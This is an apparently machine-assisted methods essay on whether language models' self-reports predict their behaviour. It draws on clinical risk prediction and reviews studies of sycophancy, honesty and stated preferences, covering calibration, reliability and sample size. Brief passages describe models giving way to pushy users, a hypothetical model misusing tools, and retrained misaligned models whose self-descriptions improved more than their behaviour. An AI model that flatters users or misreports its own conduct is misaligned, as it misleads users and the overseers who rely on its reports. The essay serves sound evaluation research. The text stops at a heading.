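The human evidence suggests that a self-rating carries some information about future violence and works best when added to other predictors. This finding can't be applied directly to language models, because a patient remembers a lifetime of conduct and a model usually remembers no earlier conversations. But investigators can use the same design, asking about a specific act within a specific period and comparing the answer with other predictors on the same cases.

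### Good ranking with the wrong rates

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an instrument gives four patients a 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent chance of violence, dividing every figure by ten doesn't change the AUC, even though at most one of the two sets of percentages can be right. A high AUC, like a high correlation, is therefore not evidence of calibration.

Clinical researchers have mostly neglected calibration. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients leaving secure hospitals, of which 33 were retrospective and 16 were prospective. Pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from .64 to .72 across four instruments, but only one study reported calibration.

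Calibration is also easy to lose when an instrument moves to a new place, because it depends on the *base rate*, the overall frequency of the outcome. Suppose the base rate is $p_1$ in one hospital and $p_2$ in another, and the instrument separates violent from nonviolent patients equally well in both. Then the odds of violence at every score change by a factor of

$$\frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}.$$

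If a score means a 50 percent chance of violence in a hospital where the base rate is 20 percent, the same score means only about a 17 percent chance in a hospital where the base rate is 5 percent, even though the AUC is identical in both. Similarly, self-reported percentages that are accurate in a test full of pushy users could be far too high for ordinary conversations.

A low base rate also makes most alarms false. Imagine that a developer lists 10,000 situations, that the model would misuse its tools in 100 of them (1 percent), and that the developer asks the model about each one. Suppose the self-reports have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, which is better than most violence instruments achieve. They correctly flag 80 of the 100 dangerous situations, but they also flag 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

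$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.10 \times 0.99} \approx 0.075,$$

or about 7.5 percent. With a base rate of 20 percent, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 67 percent of alarms correct. In the study by Skeem and colleagues, 31 percent of the patients who gave a warning about themselves went on to be seriously violent. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 1 percent are violent, that would fall to about 2 percent.

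Whether 7.5 percent is good enough depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If the developer runs more tests, the self-reports are very useful, because examining 1,070 situations finds 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. If the developer instead blocks the model from the task, they will block about twelve harmless tasks for every dangerous one.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

On the Norwegian ward, 2 of the 44 patients whom staff judged to be at low risk were violent, as were 8 of the 18 at moderate risk, but only 1 of the 4 at high risk. Four patients are too few to draw conclusions from. But staff had imposed restrictions on three of those four, compared with 44 percent of the moderate group, and Roaldset and colleagues point out that closer supervision may have prevented violence that staff had correctly predicted.

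Acting on a forecast doesn't always prevent the predicted outcome. Roaldset and colleagues cite three randomized trials in which using a short checklist of warning signs cut violence and coercive measures by 30 to 70 percent. But in the trial that produced the Dutch self-ratings, planning care around the assessments did not reduce incidents. An investigator therefore can't assume that when a predicted outcome doesn't occur, the intervention prevented it.

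One way to test a forecast is to see what happens when nobody acts on it. This is seldom possible with forecasts about people, but a 1966 US Supreme Court case, *Baxstrom*, came close. *Risky Business* (2011) recounts that 966 patients from maximum-security hospitals were freed or moved to lower security after the ruling, and only 20 percent were later reconvicted. If they had stayed where they were, the low level of violence in the community would have been credited to their confinement. Reconviction misses some violence, but the figure still suggests that the hospitals had held many people who were not dangerous.

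Other people's actions can also affect the criterion itself. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* criticizes a study that compared attackers who were stopped with attackers who succeeded. The difference between the groups reflects police work as well as the attackers' intentions. Two of the five warning signs that differed significantly were more common among the attackers who were stopped.

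The same thing can happen when a developer retrains a model after a worrying self-report. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 situations. Without retraining, it would misbehave in 40 percent of the flagged situations and 5 percent of the others, so its self-report is very informative. The developer then retrains it on the flagged situations, which removes 90 percent of the misbehavior in them. In a follow-up, the model misbehaves in 4 percent of the flagged situations and 5 percent of the others, so the self-report looks worthless.

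The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the self-report had been a false alarm, the retrained model would also behave well, and the developer could wrongly claim that retraining had averted a problem. Testing only the retrained model doesn't show whether there was no problem to begin with or retraining prevented a real one.

Unlike a hospital, a developer can keep a copy of the model from before the retraining and run both copies through the same situations. The old copy's behavior shows whether the forecast was right, and the difference between the copies shows what the retraining achieved. This doesn't work for behavior that appears only with real users, because a developer can't responsibly release the old copy to see what it does.

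Evaluators also need to question the model again after retraining, because the earlier forecast was about a different model. They need to check the new answers separately. When Vaugrante and colleagues repaired their misaligned models, self-assessed harmfulness fell much further than measured harmfulness, so a reassuring second report may only mean that retraining changed how the model describes itself.

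Leaving out the retrained models creates a different problem, range restriction on the self-report. If developers retrain every model that gives a worrying self-report, only models that gave reassuring ones remain for the follow-up, and the correlation between self-report and behavior will look too low. Asking the questions may itself change how a model behaves, which is an issue for question design.

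### What to borrow from the clinical checklists

Two current checklists cover clinical prediction models, including those built with machine learning. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what researchers should report, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the risk of bias. Ogonah and colleagues used the earlier version of PROBAST+AI, which has 20 questions in four areas. A study is at high risk of bias if the answer to any question is "no" or "probably no". They rated 49 of their 50 studies at high risk, mainly because the studies had not assessed calibration. Since nearly every study got the same rating, the individual answers are more useful than the overall verdict for choosing between studies.

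The four areas carry over to self-reports with little change:

| Area | What to look for in a study of AI self-reports |
|---|---|
| Participants | Which models and situations the investigators included, and whether they dropped any for reasons that emerged only later |
| Predictors | The exact question and settings, the date of the answers, and whether the person who wrote the question knew the results |
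| Outcome | One definition of the behavior for all situations, and graders who have not seen the self-reports |
| Analysis | The number of situations in which the behavior occurred, the treatment of refusals, and calibration as well as ranking |

The precision of an AUC depends heavily on how many times the behavior occurred. Even in a study of 1,000 situations, if the model misbehaved in only ten, the AUC will be about as imprecise as the one from the 63 patients.

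TRIPOD+AI also covers registration, access to the protocol, funding and conflicts of interest. In the review by Singh and colleagues, 25 studies had the instrument's designer or translator as an author, and none disclosed this as a conflict. Readers of a self-report study need to know whether the company that trained the model also wrote the questions, graded the behavior or decided which results to publish.

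## Writing the question and separating it from the behavior

An investigator can satisfy every item on those checklists and still learn nothing if the question is too vague to have a right answer. If a model agrees with the statement "I stand by my answers", no measured rate of giving way on legal questions would clearly prove it wrong. The question has to describe the same behavior that the test counts. The model also has to answer it where the answer can't affect that behavior, usually in a separate conversation.

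### From a trait to a checkable prediction

The psychologist Icek Ajzen, in *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, advises researchers to define the behavior by its target, action, context and time before writing any questions. His example is exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. The questions about intention, other people's approval and confidence all use this definition. It doesn't specify a place, so a run in the park and a session at home both count, and the researcher has to record both.

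The same four elements turn a vague statement about firmness into a question about the pushback test:

| Element | "I stand by my answers" | The pushback test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Any answer, including opinions and mistakes | A correct answer to a multiple-choice law question |
| Action | Apologizing, hedging, conceding a point or switching | Choosing a different option the second time |
| Context | Any kind of pressure | One message in which the user insists on another option |
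| Time | Any time | The next reply, from the current version of the model |

The question could then be: "Suppose you have answered 100 multiple-choice law questions correctly. After each answer, the user sends one message insisting that another option is right. In how many of the 100 cases would you choose a different option in your next reply?"

Small differences in wording can make an accurate model look wrong. In the earlier example, a model answered 16 of 20 law questions correctly and abandoned 4 of those answers, which is 25 percent of its correct answers but 20 percent of all the questions. If the investigator asks about "100 law questions" and leaves out "correctly", the right reply is 20, and scoring it against 25 creates a five-point error through the investigator's wording. A model might also count saying "you may be right" as abandoning its answer, when the test counts only the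 option it chooses. It is safest to write the scoring rule first and copy its terms into the question, along with the exact message that the simulated user will send.

For a model, the time of a behavior includes the model's version as well as the point in the conversation. Ajzen warns that for patients who have just had surgery, exercise before the operation may be a poor predictor of exercise after it. An update can similarly make a model's old percentages irrelevant.

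### Why broad traits predict single acts weakly

Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior above about .20, according to research that Kocielnik and colleagues cite. People's stated intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about .47. A trait is a tendency across many situations, but a single act also depends on who is asking, what is at stake and many other circumstances. These influences partly cancel when a researcher averages over many acts. If a trait correlates $r$ with each of $m$ acts, and the acts correlate $\rho$ with one another, the trait correlates with their average at

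$$\frac{r\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}.$$

With $r = .20$ and $\rho = .10$, the correlation rises from .20 for one act to about .53 for the average of 20 acts. A broad questionnaire might therefore predict how often a model gives way across many kinds of users and tasks, yet be almost useless for predicting what it does on law questions. A developer who needs the broad claim can also ask many specific questions, average the answers, and check each one separately.

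Specific wording doesn't guarantee accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar described each situation and asked for a frequency, but the average correlation between the answers and measured rates was only .04.

### The same questions in one conversation and in two

Kocielnik and colleagues varied both how specific the questions were and whether the models answered them in the same conversation as the task. Their 11 models did four tasks:

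- In a card game, the model decided in each of 20 rounds how many cards to turn over, up to 32. Each extra card could add to its winnings but raised the risk of losing them all.
- In the sycophancy task, it judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged each again after a user suggested the opposite answer.
- In the honesty task, it answered 30 general-knowledge questions and rated its confidence twice.
- In the implicit bias task, it assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to social groups.

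The specific items came from Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that a person's attitude, sense of social pressure and sense of control shape an intention that leads to the act. Each set of items named one of two policies for the task. For sycophancy, the policies were judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain. The investigators then scored how well the model's behavior fit the policy in the items. The broad items were the 44 statements of a Big Five inventory.

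In one arrangement, the model answered the items and did the task in the same conversation, with no instruction in either part to be consistent. In the other, it did them in separate conversations with the same settings and opening instructions. The table gives the correlations between the specific items and behavior. The last two columns give the correlations between the two arrangements, one for the reports and one for the behavior.

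| Task | Report and behavior, same conversation | Report and behavior, separate conversations | Reports across arrangements | Behavior across arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The Big Five items did not predict behavior. Even when the items and the task were in the same conversation, the best correlation on each of the first three tasks was .06 or .07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

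The comparison favored the specific items because they named the same policy that the investigators used to score the behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they meant to test specificity. The Big Five scores were also unreliable. When the investigators repeated the inventory with the same model and settings, the two sets of scores correlated at only .01 to .10. Differences between runs were therefore mostly noise, which can't predict behavior in a later conversation. When the investigators compared the models' averages, models that rated themselves more neurotic took fewer risks, which is consistent with averaging helping. But this was one of only two significant results in eight such comparisons, and the other was the opposite of what one would expect.

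The average correlation for the first three tasks in the same conversation was .40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as matching the human figures for intentions. That comparison is too favorable to the models, because in Ajzen's exercise example the researcher waits three months before asking people what they did. The closer equivalent is the separate conversations, where the correlations were .53, −.07 and .12.

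Only two models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations when the investigators pooled all four tasks. Claude 4.5 Haiku went from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. The other nine were all around zero or below, including Qwen3 235B, which fell from .72, the second-highest correlation, to −.14. The two positive results are probably not luck, even in a sample of 11 models, because both also stayed positive, at .40 and .50, when the investigators gave the models different characters to play instead of varying the settings. The correlation that remained for honesty also depends heavily on a few models. Three scored between .86 and .97, and seven scored .15 or less.

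The result for implicit bias was negative. Strangely, the models that most strongly endorsed unbiased sorting followed that policy least closely. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. A simpler explanation is that the models nearly always reported preferring the unbiased policy and sorted the words stereotypically regardless of the items' content.

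The wording of the prompts limits all of these results. For the specific items, the investigators told each model that it was participating in a behavioral study and should not mention being an AI. Some ratings may therefore describe an imagined human participant rather than the model.

### How a report becomes an instruction

The effect of moving the questionnaire out of the conversation was clearest for sycophancy. The models' reports stayed fairly similar (.59), but their behavior in one arrangement was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−.02). Behavior also changed more than reports did for honesty. In the card game and the implicit bias task, the reports changed more than the behavior, so unstable behavior doesn't explain every weak correlation.

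The models adopted the user's answer in 55 percent of dilemmas when the conversation contained no questionnaire. The rate fell to 43 percent after items about deferring when uncertain, and to almost zero after items about independent judgment. Even the Big Five inventory, which doesn't mention the task, lowered it to 17 percent.

If the conversation already contains the statement "I am committed to following independent judgement" and a rating of 7, the most natural continuation is a reply that shows independent judgment. Developers also train chat models to follow instructions in a conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a question about a policy therefore works as a weak instruction to follow it.

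Asking a model a question may affect its later behavior more than the answer it gives. For each setting, Kocielnik and colleagues calculated how much more highly a model rated one policy than the other, and how much its behavior differed after the two sets of items. These differences correlated at .46 in the card game but at −.02 for sycophancy, where models that favored independence more strongly in their ratings did not tend to change their behavior more. The items seem to have changed the behavior whatever rating the model gave. An investigator could test this by replacing the model's ratings with their opposites before the task begins. If the behavior stays the same, the items are responsible for the change, not the ratings.

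Putting a self-report in the conversation doesn't reliably make the model's behavior match it. *Mind the Gap* put each model's stated ranking of 16 values in the opening instructions and told the model to follow it strictly in a set of dilemmas. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices rose for a few models and fell for many others, including all the Claude models. It may be easier for a model to follow one named policy than to apply a ranking of 16 values to a complicated case.

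A developer who asks for the self-report and runs the test in the same conversation may therefore overestimate how accurate the self-report is. The developer may also overestimate how safe the model is, because users won't begin their conversations with a questionnaire about independent judgment. If a short question at the start of a conversation made a model less sycophantic, it might be a useful safeguard, but the developer would still need to measure the behavior without it.

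Kocielnik and colleagues assigned models 30 characters, such as a retired businessman and a former Olympic discus thrower. This made self-reports more repeatable in three quarters of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't make them consistently better at predicting behavior. When self-reports and behavior were measured in separate conversations, the correlation between them rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty. A company that gives its chatbot a persona may get a distinctive and consistent self-description that predicts the chatbot's behavior no better than before.

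### Asking people can also change what they do

Psychologists call a milder version of this problem the *question-behavior effect*. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 percent. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests of the effect, covering nearly 55,000 participants. On average, asking the question shifted behavior by 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for unpublished studies.

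The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than in ordinary life (0.17), and it faded with time. It was not reliable for risky or undesirable behavior. Questions that asked people to predict their behavior had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for questions about intentions, but the difference was not significant.

Critics think even these modest figures are too high. In a commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) point out that Wood and colleagues included studies without random assignment. Their own review of 33 randomized comparisons on health behavior found an effect of only 0.09. The one preregistered trial in that review found no effect, and neither did two large later trials on cancer screening and organ donation. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the effect may matter more as a source of error in laboratory research than as a tool for public health.

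The human evidence therefore supports the general concern but can't explain the size of the change in models. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the leading explanations in people, and a fall from 55 percent to almost zero is far larger than the typical human effect. The problem is also much easier to avoid with a model. Researchers studying people need a comparison group who never heard the question, because people remember it. A model without memory between conversations can answer the question in one conversation and do the task in another.

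Wood and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's predictions of what they *will* do correlated better with their behavior than their intentions did. But asking people for a prediction may also change their behavior more than asking about their intentions. Researchers who study people have to weigh the better correlation against the greater influence, while those who study a model can ask for a prediction and remove its influence by starting a new conversation.

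### Preferences that predicted advice but not performance

Stated preferences and behavior can remain related even when researchers collect them in separate conversations. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute collected all stated preferences and behavior in separate queries. They showed five models pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asked which had the more positive impact on the world. The resulting rankings agreed closely (.91 to .92) with rankings the models gave directly.

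The researchers then posed as users. Sometimes they said they had won money and wanted advice on donating it. At other times they asked for help with a reading question, or with a harder task that required tools, and said that a good result would bring money to a particular recipient. When a model refused, the researchers repeated the request up to 100 times and counted the attempts.

| Behavior | Correlation with stated preference | Where the link held |
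|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two recipients should get a donation | .94 to .98 | All five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | .80 to .91 | All five models |
| Refusing donation advice more often for less-preferred recipients | .57 to .83 | All five models |
| Answering reading questions correctly | −.24 to .64 | Two models, with tiny effects |
| Refusing reading questions more often for less-preferred recipients | −.54 to .69 | One of the three models that refused |
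| Completing tasks with tools | No significant effect | None |

The correlations for donation advice are very high, but naming the charity with the more positive impact is almost the same task as telling a user which charity to support. The finding on refusals is more informative because the preference question didn't mention refusing. However, controversial recipients might be both less preferred and more likely to trigger a refusal, in which case the preference would predict the refusals without causing them.

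The effects on performance were small and inconsistent. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged from 88.9 percent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most-preferred. A third model showed signs of the opposite pattern. Slama and colleagues had preregistered that a positive result in two models would count as weak evidence of a general effect. The test of longer tasks covered only ten recipients per model, so it could have missed a small effect.

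Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more sensitive test of performance. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and were promised that winning a competition would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for an outcome the model favored in 51.2 percent of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the resulting work won 76.8 percent of the time. The models could write better when prompted to, so the tasks and judges could have revealed an effect of the models' preferences.

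These failures don't show that the models misreported their preferences, because nobody asked them whether they would work harder for one recipient than another. In Ajzen's terms, the preference question matched the behavior's target but not its action. To test self-knowledge properly, researchers would ask the model how many of 100 reading questions it would answer correctly if the prize went to a given recipient. A model that said the recipient made no difference would have been nearly right.

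### How the permitted answers change the result

The list of permitted answers can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Mind the Gap* compares 24 models' stated rankings of values such as privacy and truthfulness with the values that guided their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Either set of questions could permit neutral answers ("equal" or "it depends").

When the models had to choose a side in both the questions about values and the dilemmas, agreement between their answers varied widely. Allowing neutral answers only in the questions about values raised agreement considerably, from about .2 to about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models. Because the models themselves were unchanged, a researcher could report good self-knowledge or none by choosing the answer format.

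The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which explains both changes. In the questions about values, models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. The comparisons that remained were those where the model had a definite preference, and these agreed better with its behavior. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral so often that too few choices remained to produce a ranking. The .7 therefore measures how well definite preferences match forced choices, and it may not apply when a user lets the model say "it depends".

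A claim that self-knowledge improves with capability could also depend on the answer format, which a single line in the prompt can change. When only the questions about values allowed neutral answers, more capable models showed better agreement (a rank correlation of .58 across 16 models). When all questions forced a choice, the correlation was −.2 and not significant.

An investigator can treat neutral answers as behavior to predict instead of discarding them. The model would estimate how often it would choose each side and how often it would say "it depends", and the investigator would count how often it gives each of the three answers. A model that is usually undecided could then get credit for predicting that.

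### Rules for wording, order and sessions

For the pushback test, the following rules would avoid most of these problems:

1. Ask how often the model *would* change its answer. Don't ask whether it intends to stand firm or ought to, because the reply may describe an ideal.
2. Don't tell the model to answer as a human participant or to hide that it is an AI, unless the deployed system will have the same instruction.
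3. Decide in advance how to score "I can't say" and refusals, and report how often they occur. Let the model give the same kinds of reply in the test that it can give to real users.
4. Ask about each of the 57 subjects in a new conversation. If the model sees its earlier percentages, it may adjust later ones to look consistent or to spread them out. A single list might help it compare subjects, so an investigator who prefers one should shuffle the order and repeat the list several times.
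5. Collect the self-reports before measuring the behavior. With separate conversations and an unchanged model, the order makes no difference to the model, but the investigator can't then word the questions to fit the results.
6. Start the pushback test in a new conversation with memory off. Use the same model version, opening instructions and persona as for the self-report, and leave out any mention of the earlier questions.
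7. Run some extra pushback tests with the question left in the conversation. The difference in rates shows how much asking changes the behavior. Report these results separately, and don't use them to judge whether the prediction was accurate.

The sixth rule has one exception. If the deployed system will ask the model to assess itself at the start of every conversation, the behavioral test should include that assessment, because it will be part of the context in which users meet the model. The self-report being examined should still come from a separate conversation.

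## Measuring the behavior and setting the sample size

A good question is of little use if the behavior is measured badly, and chance affects every measured rate. Suppose a model would abandon 25 percent of its correct law answers in the long run, and the pushback test includes 16 such answers. On average, the model would abandon four of them, but in about one test in seven the measured rate will fall below 12 percent or rise above 38 percent. A model that correctly predicted 25 percent would then look wrong.

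### How noise hides a real relation

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences and not from noise. It runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Low reliability in either the self-reports or the behavior lowers the correlation between them. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the classic formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of report} \times \text{reliability of behavior}}.$$

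Random noise widens the spread of two quantities without affecting how they vary together. A correlation is calculated by dividing by both spreads, so noise brings it closer to zero. If the true correlation is .50 and the reliabilities are .80 for the reports and .50 for the behavior, an investigator should expect to observe a correlation of only about .32.

Even a perfect predictor can't predict the noise in the measured behavior. The highest correlation it could be expected to reach is the *noise ceiling*, which is the square root of the behavior's reliability. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, points out that without a ceiling, a weak predictor and an unpredictable target look the same. A correlation of .40 is poor if the ceiling is .95 but quite good if it is .50. *VIPBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge voices, instead uses "noise ceiling" for the reliability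 itself, .705, because that is the most variance a model could explain. The ceiling for a correlation would be the square root of that, .84.

To estimate reliability from data, an investigator can randomly split each situation's trials into two halves, calculate the rate in each half, and correlate the two sets of rates across situations. This correlation, $h$, underestimates the reliability of the full set of trials because each half has only half as many. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it to $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of .50 between halves implies a reliability of .67 and a ceiling of .82.

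### Reliability in the pushback test

Investigators can also estimate reliability before collecting any data. If the true rates vary across situations with standard deviation $s$ around a mean of $p$, and each rate comes from $n$ trials, then

$$\text{reliability} \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2 + p(1-p)/n}.$$

*Reliability formula*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), applies a formula of this form to hospitals' readmission rates. Suppose that the model gives way in 30 percent of cases on average, that its true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across subjects, and that the investigator runs 30 trials in each subject. The variance of the true rates is .15², or .0225, and noise adds .21/30, or .007. Reliability is therefore about .76 and the ceiling about .87. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (Kadlec, Walsh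 and colleagues, 2024) has a slightly more exact formula, which gives .78 and .88.

Reliability depends on the situations as well as the test. If the model's true rates varied across situations by only 5 points instead of 15, the same 30 trials would give a reliability of .26 and a ceiling of .51. *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), John Adams's RAND tutorial, likewise explains that a measure can be precise for each doctor and still fail to tell doctors apart if they all perform about equally well.

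This problem is worse in agent tests because each trial is expensive. Blandfort and Pawar ran eight episodes for each rate in their airline test, which would give a reliability of about .46 and a ceiling of .68 if the mean and spread were the same. Self-reports cost much less to collect, so an investigator can improve them by asking each question many times and averaging the answers.

### Twenty-five models and 151 human raters

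Self-reports may have done badly in earlier studies because the behavior was noisy or because the questionnaires were written for humans. Contreras (2026) examined both explanations in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. A factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, reduced the statements to 100 items on five scales. The scales were very consistent, with scores from one half of each model's runs correlating at .965 or more with scores from the other half.

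Each of the 25 models replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, which produced 2,500 samples of behavior. A group of 151 people made 906 ratings of 300 of these samples. Three LLM judges, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each scored all the samples except those from their own company's models. The table shows correlations across the models, with the ceiling for the human ratings in the last column.

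| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .56 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95 percent interval from −.07 to .18. Noisy ratings can't explain a figure this low. If the true correlation were .50 on every scale, the ceilings imply an observed average of about .33. The result for guardedness is the most informative, because human raters measured it most reliably and agreed most with the judges on it. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it far more guarded than average.

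Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of .40, or 71 percent of its ceiling, although the interval (−.18 to .70) includes zero. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12), so if the first correlation is real, it probably concerns unrequested extras more than length.

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation, which is .71 for verbosity. This correction is unstable when reliability is low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* simulated a true correlation of .80 and got corrected values from .38 to 1.72. Dividing both ends of the verbosity interval by the ceiling gives −.32 to 1.25, which rules out only true correlations below −.32. Measuring the behavior more reliably would help more than this correction. By the general form of the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability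 of .80 would take about 90 human ratings per model for guardedness and 330 for verbosity, compared with a median of 37 in the study.

The study has other weaknesses as a test of self-knowledge. Each model's human score for a trait averaged ratings over all 20 prompts, though only four were designed to bring out that trait. On the four prompts meant for guardedness, the correlation with self-reports was .35, compared with −.14 over all 20. The higher correlation could easily be chance, since it wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests, but we would expect it if irrelevant prompts were diluting the behavior. Statements and scenarios about the same tendencies also produced self-reports that ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −.07), so there was no single self-report to validate.

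Contreras preregistered the study, but it is concurrent because the models answered the questionnaire from March 19 to 26, 2026, and produced the behavior from March 24 to 27. Contreras added the LLM judges, the reliability estimates and the word counts after preregistering, and disclosed this. An earlier version of the analysis failed to reverse the scores of items that ran in the opposite direction. Fixing this removed a positive correlation for guardedness and weakened the evidence about LLM judges. Testing the scoring code on invented data with a known answer before seeing any real results would probably have caught the mistake.

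### When self-reports and LLM judges share a bias

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated .53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with the human raters'. An investigator who used only LLM judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that related errors can raise a correlation instead of lowering it. Suppose that models and judges have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and that this idea accounts for 30 percent of the variance in both the self-reports and the judges' ratings. The two will correlate at .30 even if the self-reports contain no information about behavior. More samples won't remove this agreement, nor will more judges with the same bias.

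The evidence that this happened is only suggestive. The difference between .53 and .18 was significant (*p* = .04), but it would not be after correcting for tests on all five scales. Contreras also tested whether one common factor could explain all three sets of scores. If it could, the correlation between self-reports and human scores should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about .32. The observed .18 is lower, but with 25 models the gap could be due to chance. Adjusting for response length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the agreement with the judges to .67, so these features didn't explain it.

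LLM judges also have simpler biases. Their verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, compared with .44 for human ratings. The safest criterion is one that needs no judgment, such as whether the model chose a different option in the pushback test. Where judgment is unavoidable, people should rate a sample of the same transcripts, and the investigator should check whether self-reports agree with the human ratings as well as with the LLM judge's. This can take many raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), a project on the meaning of language, estimated that a reliability of .90 would require about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context.

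### How many situations to measure

*Power* is the chance that a study will detect a relation of a given size if it exists. The usual target is 80 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. For a correlation $r$, the number of situations required is about

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive and the 0.84 sets the power. The logarithm puts correlations on a scale where their sampling error is about the same whatever their size. Detecting a correlation of .30 takes about 85 situations. With 25, an investigator can reliably detect only correlations of about .53 or more, and with all 57 exam subjects, about .36 or more. A study of 25 situations that finds no significant correlation does not show that the model lacks self-knowledge. The same formula applies to studies across models, and Contreras estimates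 that confirming the .40 correlation for verbosity would take about 50 models.

The $r$ in the formula is the correlation the investigator expects to *observe*, after noise has lowered it. The table assumes a true correlation of .30, perfectly repeatable self-reports, and the mean and spread from the pushback example.

| Trials per situation | Ceiling | Expected correlation | Situations needed | Total trials |
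|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .72 | .22 | 166 | 1,660 |
| 30 | .87 | .26 | 112 | 3,360 |
| 100 | .96 | .29 | 93 | 9,300 |

Adding situations is a more efficient way to detect a correlation than adding trials per situation, if the investigator can find or write enough of them. But 10 trials per situation are too few to identify which situations are risky. RAND calculated how often noise places a doctor who truly belongs in the top quarter outside it. This happens 39 percent of the time at a reliability of .50, 26 percent at .75 and 16 percent at .90. A developer who wants to add safeguards in the worst quarter of subjects would make similar mistakes, and would need about 100 trials per subject to keep the error rate near 16 percent.

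### Why repeated runs are not extra models

Contreras's 25 models each answered the questionnaire 30 times, for a total of 750 completed questionnaires. Runs of the same model hardly differ, so the effective sample size is 25. At that size, a correlation has to be beyond about .40 to be statistically significant, compared with about .07 for 750 independent models. Contreras therefore weighted the runs so that each model counted once in the factor analysis.

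The same mistake is possible within one model. Thirty law questions and 30 physics questions provide two situations for the correlation, not 60. Treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small, according to the documentation for *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) finds that on popular benchmarks with groups of related questions, correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

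The investigator can fix this by resampling whole groups. To get an interval for a correlation across 57 subjects, the investigator draws 57 subjects at random, allowing repeats, keeps all of each subject's trials, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the result depends on which subjects were in the study. For a correlation across models, the investigator draws whole models instead.

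Models from one developer resemble one another, as do related exam subjects, so it also helps to recompute the result with one such group left out at a time. When Contreras left out each developer in turn, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity ranged from .20 to .47.

### Behavior that rarely or never occurs

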